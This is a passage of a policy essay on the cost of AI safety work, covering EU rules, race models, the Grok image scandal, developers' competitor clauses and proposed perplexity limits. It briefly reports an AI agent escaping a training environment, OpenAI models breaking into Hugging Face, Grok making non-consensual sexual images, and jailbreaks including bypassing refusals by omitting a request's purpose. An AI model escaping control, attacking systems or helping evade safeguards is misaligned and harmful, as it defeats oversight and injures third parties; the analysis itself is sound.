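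Computing power may not be the only test. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (Orrick, 2025) describes the one-third figure as an indication of such a change. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing power it took. But the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

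A modifier who becomes a provider usually wouldn't have to restore the safeguards either. For an ordinary model, they mainly have to document the changes and the new training data. They would have to assess and reduce risks only if the model is one with systemic risk. Hobbyists may not even have to provide this documentation, because the European Commission (2025) treats a model as available on the market only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

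### Who answers for smaller changes

The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. If so, the travel agency could weaken a model's safeguards and the developer would still be legally responsible for the result.

A developer can shift some of this burden back by contract. Orrick recommends requiring customers to report their modifications, allow audits and repay the cost of updating legal documents. Customers can also agree to cover any fines caused by their own breach. This suits a developer with a few hundred business customers but is impractical for one whose model anyone can download, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded it.

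The Act therefore avoids the danger in Laufer and colleagues' model, where a weak rule for client firms lets the developer do less. It does so mainly because it requires so little of firms that modify AI models.

### What the EU requires of open-source releases

Developers of open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to client firms or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption has little effect on the alignment tax, since none of the waived duties requires safety training.

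To qualify, a developer has to let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. LexBlog says the developer may still verify users' identities before they download it. This gives little protection, because a verified user can legally pass the model on to someone unverified. Orrick says the licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, though the Commission hasn't defined exactly which terms it would accept.

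The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers have to test for serious risks and reduce them, even if they give the weights away. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. These rules are the part of the Act most likely to make an open-weight developer bear some of the alignment tax.

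How much testing before release protects third parties depends on what the developer tests. A model that refuses every dangerous request at release may answer them all a week later, after someone has altered it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends assessing open-weight models after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and calls for research on models that better resist it. If the altered model is dangerous, the developer can still filter its training data or withhold the weights.

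## Competition from developers that spend less on safety

A developer can avoid much of the alignment tax without publishing its weights, by spending less on safety and using the money and computing power to make its model better or cheaper. Third parties then face more risk, and rivals that keep spending on safety may lose customers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this situation as a race.

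### How the race model works

Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, its performance p and safety s are

$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. β and α measure how quickly the results improve with more computing power. If β is 0.5, a developer has to quadruple its spending to double its performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax. For a self-driving car, θ might be low or even negative, because few people would buy a car that drives fast but crashes.

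A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's performance:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The safety level s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race. The chance that nobody does is

$$\sigma = \prod_j \frac{s_j}{1+s_j}$$

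The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer also loses d. With computing power at a price of r per unit, a developer's expected payoff is

$$u = \sigma q - (1-\sigma)\,d - r\,(X_p + X_s)$$

### What a careful developer gives up

Suppose two developers each have 100 units of computing power, and performance is the square root of the units spent on it. Both have already done some basic safety work, because in this model a developer that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause a disaster.

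If both developers put all 100 units of computing power into performance, each wins half the time. If one moves 20 units to safety, its performance falls from 10 to about 8.94, and its chance of winning falls to 8.94 / 18.94, or 47.2 percent. The drop is only 2.8 percentage points because the last units spent on performance add little.

The developer uses 100 units either way, so the price of computing power doesn't affect this choice. Leaving that price out, its payoff is σ(q + d) − d. Against a lax rival, care pays only if

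$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{careful}}}{\sigma_{\text{lax}}} > \frac{0.5 + d}{0.472 + d}$$

If the developer has nothing to lose except the prize, d is 0, and the extra safety work has to multiply σ by more than 1.059. If a disaster would also cause it a loss equal to the value of the prize, d is 1, and multiplying σ by more than 1.019 is enough.

Suppose each of the two developers starts with a 95 percent chance, σ, of not causing a disaster, and 20 units of extra safety work would raise σ to 99 percent, multiplying it by 1.042.

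| Who does the extra safety work | Chance of no disaster | Payoffs if d = 0 | Payoffs if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 0.451 each | 0.354 each |
| Only one | 94% | 0.444 careful, 0.496 lax | 0.385 careful, 0.437 lax |
| Both | 98% | 0.490 each | 0.470 each |

When d is 0, each developer earns more by being lax, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0.451, although each would get 0.490 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer facing a lax rival would not gain even by removing all of its own risk, because going from 95 to 100 percent multiplies σ by only 1.053.

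When d is 1, each developer earns more by being careful, whatever the other does. In this example, being careful becomes more profitable against a lax rival once d reaches about 0.19, which is a loss of roughly a fifth of the prize. But d counts only the developer's own losses, so harm to third parties adds to it only if courts, governments or customers make the developer pay for that harm.

### Adding a careless third developer

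Adding a third developer that is too far behind to win but has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster halves σ in every row of the table. If one of the first two developers is careful, the chance of avoiding disaster then rises from about 45 to 47 percent, instead of from 90 to 94 percent.

The third developer does not change how the first two should divide a fixed 100 units, because the extra work still multiplies σ by 1.042. But it does reduce the value of buying 20 more units for safety. With d at 1 and a lax rival, that purchase would be worth about 5.7 percent of the prize without the third developer and 2.9 percent with it, while the computing power costs the same. Careful developers therefore have a reason to check what others are doing before they spend more, and some write clauses about competitors into their safety policies.

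If the third developer also has 100 units and competes for the prize, safety work puts the careful developer at a greater disadvantage. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to 30.9 percent, and with d at 0 its safety work has to multiply σ by 1.079 instead of 1.059.

### When expensive computing power makes the race safer

Governments and cloud companies can influence what developers pay for computing power. Jensen and colleagues asked whether a higher price would make a disaster less likely. For identical developers, they found that it does if and only if

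$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The reason is what happens to safety when a developer grows. If it multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety level changes by a factor of

$$c^{\,\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

When θβ is greater than α, growth makes the developer less safe, so a price rise that shrinks everyone's spending helps.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. Suppose also that a developer has a 10 percent risk of causing a disaster, and that a price rise makes it halve both kinds of spending. Its risk falls to about 7.3 percent if θ is 2 and rises to about 11.7 percent if θ is 0.5. Real developers would probably not cut both budgets by the same proportion, but Jensen and colleagues let the developers in their model choose each budget freely and still got the same rule. They checked the rule by computer for many combinations of settings but did not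 prove it.

It is hard to say whether safety keeps up as AI performance improves. Jensen and colleagues cite older research in which larger language models improved about equally at being helpful and at being harmless, which suggests that it can. With GLM-5.3, however, better performance created a new danger that its developer, Z.ai, had to deal with. Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws, and its score on ExploitBench, a test of *using* such flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended so large an increase.

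A government could take over part of one developer's alignment tax by making its computing power cheaper. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win easily and spend the rest on safety. A small subsidy can backfire. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary, explains that a narrow lead can be especially dangerous, since the developers behind may cut safety to catch up. For the same reason, helping the more careful developer does not always reduce the risk. Jensen considers it more promising to give discounts only to developers that pass a safety audit.

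### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two rivals that are racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and whoever comes second gets a share S of that value. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. The payoffs for coming first and second are

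$$\text{first} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{second} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. As long as S is below one half, going first is better once

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

Suppose deployment costs $1 billion, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each developer $100 billion, and coming second is worth nothing. A developer will deploy as soon as the system is worth $1.1 billion, even though deployment doesn't break even on average until the system is worth $12.2 billion. If a disaster would cost each developer $1 trillion instead, the break-even value rises to $112 billion, but the developer still deploys at $1.1 billion.

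In the race model, fear of a disaster leads developers to do more safety work because each can reduce the risk that way. In Tan's model, developers only decide whether to go first, and the risk is the same whoever does. This is a strong assumption, because in Tan's own equations the system becomes safer with more research time, so both developers would benefit if both waited. But Tan assumes the rival is already racing and won't wait.

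Developers that believe they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 percent, going first reduces the expected damage by $10 billion in the example above. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The people who worry most about a disaster may therefore also be the most eager to deploy first.

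Tan considers two remedies. One is to make second place worth more. If the second developer gets 40 percent of the value, the first waits until the system is worth $5.6 billion instead of $1.1 billion. The other is to impose liability only on whoever deployed the unsafe system. This cost doesn't cancel out because it appears in only one of the two payoffs. Tan calculates that the liability would have to equal twice D, which no company could pay after a catastrophe.

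### Today's chatbot market has no single winner

The race model gives the whole prize to the winner, and Tan expects second place to be worth almost nothing. The market for chatbots looks quite different. Fortune (2026) and Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, give these estimates from the research firm Apptopia:

| Chatbot app | Share in January 2025 | Share in January 2026 |
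|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% |
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% |

Other reports of Apptopia's data give higher shares, such as 17.8 percent for Grok in January 2026, apparently because they count only these three apps.

A developer that falls to second or third place in this market still has millions of customers, so it loses less by being careful than the models predict. The models may fit a race to AGI better if one developer could take most of the value.

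Leike's older comparison of DALL·E 2 with less restricted image generators looks more like competition from developers that spend less on safety, but it shows only a correlation between looser restrictions and popularity. Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download, which might have made it popular even with safeguards as strict as OpenAI's.

### How much GLM-5.2 will do

In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks that could also help someone make a weapon. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields.

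Z.ai also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A safety framework states which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai tested for these dangers and accepted them or did not test for them.

A US government test found somewhat stronger safeguards. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran downloaded copies of the model on several kinds of request:

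- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks did not change this.
- It refused none of 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component but did not state a malicious purpose.
- It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones.

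The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks did not state a bad purpose either. Z.ai seems to have trained the model to detect malicious wording rather than dangerous tasks. An attacker can easily get around this by leaving out the reason for a request. This approach also produces fewer false positives for security workers, who make up a large part of the market for such a model.

Neither test measured what Z.ai spent on safety. Chinese developers also pay for another kind of safeguard. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A developer can therefore spend a lot on controlling its model and still do little to prevent hacking.

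Z.ai was more cautious two months later, when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Two weeks is a small alignment tax, but in the race model a developer under this much pressure from richer rivals would have little reason to accept any.

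Some closed models also have weak safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI, unlike Z.ai, can still fix the copies that people use.

### Do customers leave because of refusals?

A careful developer loses customers in the way these models suggest only if the customers care about refusals, or about the better performance and lower prices that a rival can offer by spending less on safety. These reasons are hard to tell apart because customers who switch AI models usually get several changes at once.

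On Artificial Analysis's general index, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at a cost of $0.68 per task, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A customer who switched from Opus 5 to GLM-5.3 would save 71 percent per task for a model that scored three points lower. That could be worthwhile even if both models refused the same requests. Safeguards account for only a small part of such price gaps, so this customer would be leaving mostly for reasons unrelated to the alignment tax.

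*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for advanced cybersecurity work. Users could also remove the safeguards from earlier open-weight models, but Graphistry did not recommend those models for this work, so having fewer refusals was apparently not enough unless the model was also good.

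Some customers switch models because of refusals. Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 when hosted models would not read their attack logs, and rivals try to attract other customers annoyed by safeguards. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on Saturday, June 13, 2026, four days after Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on AI research and one day after it was suspended. Lambert (2026) thought in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai was eager to exploit the anger at Anthropic, and that Chinese developers had been seizing such opportunities for a year or two. But customers who switched that weekend may have wanted any model that still worked.

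Anthropic's sales suggest that refusals did not drive away most of its customers. Its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, when Fable 5 had a stricter cybersecurity classifier and, until August, blocked most biology questions. The quarter's $16.8 billion was 160 times Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025, which CAISI puts at $105 million. Anthropic was clearly not falling behind commercially, though it might have earned more with looser safeguards.

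Z.ai was also growing fast. Its revenue had doubled every year since 2022, and its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Its models' ability and low prices probably attracted investors, and its lack of a safety framework evidently did not deter them.

A better test would compare customers before and after a developer changes only its refusals. Anthropic's August update came close, because it cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent without replacing the model. If biologists and clinicians used Fable 5 much more afterwards, and other customers did not, refusals had been keeping those professionals away. Until a developer publishes usage figures from before and after such a change, the most plausible reading is that refusals matter a great deal to a few professions and that other customers care more about price and quality.

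### Grok's undressing scandal

The chatbot Grok is a test case for whether weak safeguards benefit a developer. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok available as a separate app and inside his social network, X. In late December 2025, X began letting any user ask Grok to edit a photo posted on the platform, LexisNexis reports. Grok would remove or alter the clothes of real people without their consent.

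Within days, women found that strangers had used Grok to make sexualised images from their pictures. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images from Grok on X in 24 hours, or one every 13 seconds, according to the publication Indicator. The detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated that Grok produced about one sexualised image a minute without the subject's consent. Some of the pictures showed children.

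Blocking requests to undress people in photographs would have required only ordinary techniques, and rival developers already had similar safeguards. xAI and X avoided this part of the alignment tax, and the people in the photographs were harmed as a result.

Grok's daily downloads rose at the same time, from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, Kantrowitz reports, and its market share rose from 12.0 to 15.2 percent in a month. In January Grok was among the ten most downloaded apps on Apple's App Store for the first time, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*.

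Grok was already growing quickly, though, gaining about 0.9 percentage points of market share a month between January and December 2025. In January 2026 it gained 3.2 points, more than three times as much, so something probably changed. Possible causes include the scandal's publicity, the new editing tool's many harmless uses, and the ease of making sexual images. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) thought promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth.

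The scandal did not deter Grok's largest investor either. In February, the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the deal is weak evidence of what independent investors thought.

Grok's growth shows that a developer can cause serious and very public harm without losing customers in the short run, though it doesn't prove that weak safeguards attract customers. Most of the people harmed were not the ones choosing which app to download.

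### What xAI and X stood to lose

After the outcry, X restricted image generation so that Grok's account on X could no longer post such pictures, but Reuters found in early February that the separate Grok chatbot still made them on request. The companies had applied the safeguard where the images were most visible but not in the chatbot.

Authorities in Europe, India, Malaysia and Britain opened investigations. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The mother of one of Musk's children also sued xAI.

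Unlike the disasters in Tan's model, a fine falls on the careless company and not on its rivals. But it deters carelessness only if it is likely enough. If a company expects a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, 10 percent of its revenue, the expected cost is 2 percent of revenue. Weak safeguards are still profitable if they add more than that in profit. Delay weakens deterrence further. Grok's downloads nearly doubled within weeks, while Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

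Users of X did not clearly punish the company. Meta's rival network Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users in early January, compared with 125 million for X, but 9to5Mac (2026) attributes the lead mostly to a longer trend.

Regulators have since moved towards rules that apply to every company. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

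Under a European ban on AI tools that undress people in images, a company that refuses these requests no longer loses European customers to competitors that would otherwise accept them, as long as those competitors obey the law. But someone running a modified open-weight image generator on a private computer is much harder for regulators to find than a company.

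## Voluntary safety commitments when others do not pay

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 AI companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025 and that most risk management is still voluntary. Z.ai did not publish such a framework for GLM-5.2. A developer that keeps its promises bears the alignment tax while careless rivals avoid it, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written down what they may do if a rival takes less care.

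### What each developer may do

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability, one that could worsen an existing route to severe harm, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must then confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

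OpenAI presumably means safeguards more protective than the rival's. If the rival has none, almost any safeguards meet that condition. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet once a dangerous model is public, because OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it will do only if they are careful too. In either case, it plans to keep classifiers against biological and chemical weapons that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Its promises to delay a model depend on what competitors do and apply only to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or are part of an AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress.

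Anthropic promises to delay such a model until it is safe enough if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. It makes the same promise if it has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition is met if even one careless rival has a highly capable model. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in that case, but has not promised one.

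Google's clause is the least conspicuous. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists what Google may consider when deciding whether the risk of misuse left after safeguards is acceptable, including the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. Google explains that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The framework doesn't list this consideration for the safeguards on models that could automate AI research.

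| Developer | What a rival has to do | What the developer may then do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Loosen its own requirements | The four conditions, including a public announcement |
| Anthropic | Have, or soon have, a highly capable model without a strong safety case | Continue with its own highly capable model | The protections it plans regardless of rivals |
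| Google | Offer a similarly capable public model with few safeguards | Treat its own release as adding little risk | Its judgement of the other factors on the list |

Each developer decides for itself whether a rival's conduct qualifies. The public should at least learn if OpenAI uses its clause. Google's clause doesn't require an announcement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without the public knowing.

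Anthropic has also written a clause under which a competitor's better safeguards could raise Anthropic's own standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### How the clauses changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

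OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, in response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the level of assurance safeguards must provide.

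Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first framework in May 2024. With the third version, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described more explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable. The April 2026 version includes the comparison with other companies' models because, according to Google, some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, welcomes several improvements but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Outside accountability matters more when a company is deciding whether its rivals' behaviour excuses what it does itself.

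Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

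Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before keeping it had let such rivals overtake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

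A rigid promise can require useless or harmful actions in circumstances nobody foresaw, but rivals and governments can't rely on a promise that its maker may withdraw once it looks expensive. Withdrawing one promise also makes the next less valuable, including the new promise to delay when competitors are careful.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April it clarified that it might pause even if none of the competitor commitments apply. In July it narrowed the definition of a doubling in the pace of progress. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady, the threshold doesn't count as crossed, and the delay commitments that rely on it don't apply.

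### The case against acting alone

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace, and the same dangerous models could still be built. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, since both depend on having leading models and the revenue from them.

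This is a serious argument, but it is also convenient for a company that earns billions by continuing. It holds only if a careful developer does more good by staying at the front than harm by intensifying the race. Anthropic has invented safeguards that others could use, but nobody can observe how fast its rivals would have moved without it.

The argument is also much stronger against long pauses than against safeguards that need little extra computing power. Delaying every new model by a month could have cost Anthropic as much as $2 billion in one quarter, by an upper estimate based on its revenue, while its newest bioweapons classifiers use about 1 percent more computing power. A developer can run such classifiers for years without falling behind. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep the classifiers whatever its rivals do, and makes only the delays depend on them.

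Google's reasoning about added risk can be correct for each developer and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models and 100 attackers will use whichever model helps them. If both models have working safeguards, no attacker gets help. If one developer drops its safeguards, all 100 attackers get help from its model. The other developer's safeguards then stop nobody, so it can drop them without adding harm. But once both developers have dropped their safeguards, neither can reduce the harm by restoring its own alone.

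In this example, a developer that cares enough about the attacks has good reason to keep its safeguards as long as the other does. It mainly needs to know that the other will. Providing that assurance is easier than achieving cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gains by being lax even when its rival is careful. The race model of Jensen and colleagues can produce such a dilemma.

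### Which reasons for restraint survive an open-weight rival

A developer can still reduce its own contribution to harm because, in practice, attackers don't all switch models at once. Suppose 10 attackers a month would misuse a closed model if it had no safeguards. After six months, a comparable open-weight model comes out, and 8 of the 10 can use it instead, while the other two lack the skill or the hardware.

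Working safeguards on the closed model would stop 60 attackers in the first six months and 36 over the next 18 months. The total of 96 is 40 percent of the 240 they would have stopped over two years without the open-weight model. This smaller benefit can still justify a cheap classifier, but a long delay becomes harder to defend.

Some people would also say that a company shouldn't help with an attack even if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. This moral reason still applies in full, because it doesn't depend on whether refusing changes the outcome.

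Restraint also gives defenders time. Its value depends on how quickly they use it, since open-weight models lag only about four to seven months behind in hacking. If defenders repair a share r of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, the share still vulnerable after n months is

$$(1-r)^n$$

With a six-month head start, organisations that repair 30 percent of their remaining systems each month would repair 88 percent of the total. Those that repair 2 percent a month would repair 11 percent.

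This reply therefore holds for software that its owners update quickly, but barely for old hospital equipment. It is even weaker for biological weapons, because software updates can't protect people from them and six months is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine. For such dangers, it matters more whether developers of open-weight models remove dangerous knowledge before release, as Moonshot tried to do for hacking.

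Lawmakers can also require all companies to do what one company does voluntarily. GovAI reports that 11 other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's, and that these policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Once one developer has used a safeguard without an excessive burden, it is difficult for others to tell lawmakers that the safeguard is impossible.

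The strongest argument for voluntary commitments is that lawmakers can copy them. A law can keep protecting people long after an open-weight model has caught up with the original developer's, and it can require the developer of the next open-weight model to do some of the safety work before release. But lawmakers may also copy the weaker parts of these commitments. If every leading company's policy makes its strictest promises depend on what competitors do, a law modelled on those policies may include the same exception.

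A careful developer may also attract customers. A bank might prefer a supplier whose models don't leak data or damage its systems, but still choose an open-weight model with weak safeguards because it is free. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while Fable 5 had strict safeguards, which suggests that customers tolerated the safeguards but doesn't show that the safeguards attracted them. This reply has less evidence behind it than the others.

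### The Paris Call

If restraint achieves more when everyone practises it, developers and governments have a reason to agree on it. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

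The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence is striking because its framework stresses that some safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them. The US and Chinese governments have authority over most of the leading developers, including the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models.

The Call does little to share the alignment tax. A signatory can decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for a particular model, and nobody has agreed to delay a release. Incident alerts are more promising because they add little burden and are useful even if some companies don't take part. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, the public learned who was responsible only five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

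### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI proposed something stricter later that month. Jakub Pachocki first suggested limits based on a measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes that developers agree on limits to how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

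Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before the later stages teach it to be a useful assistant. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of pᵢ at each of n positions, its loss and perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so developers would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity until they have the required safeguards.

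Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to an AI agent's escape from a closed training environment by temporarily halting work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Such a halt is the most severe form of the alignment tax, and the proposal would spread the burden by making every developer stop at the same point.

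It leaves the hardest parts open, though. Constantin notes that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Without a checker, a developer can't know whether its rivals have stopped too, and it needs that assurance before it stops.

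Publishing the measurements already put OpenAI at some disadvantage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

### Kaplan's objections to the measure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published four days after the Altman–Brockman proposal, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agreed that AI must not repeatedly improve itself without human oversight, and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

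Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training in which it attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
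| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable, scoring 12 points higher. A loss limit would also barely distinguish between Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

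Developers could also game the measure by adjusting how they set up training or format the test, which can change the number without making the model any less capable. oaoage adds that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common limit would need a common test run by somebody independent.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A safety rule would then change how developers build powerful models without stopping them.

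Despite these objections, a limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models that reason before answering. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

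Halving the speed would give safety researchers and defenders considerably more time. But Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, particularly if a limit leads developers to put all their effort into later training. Kaplan predicts that response, so the actual slowdown would probably be smaller.

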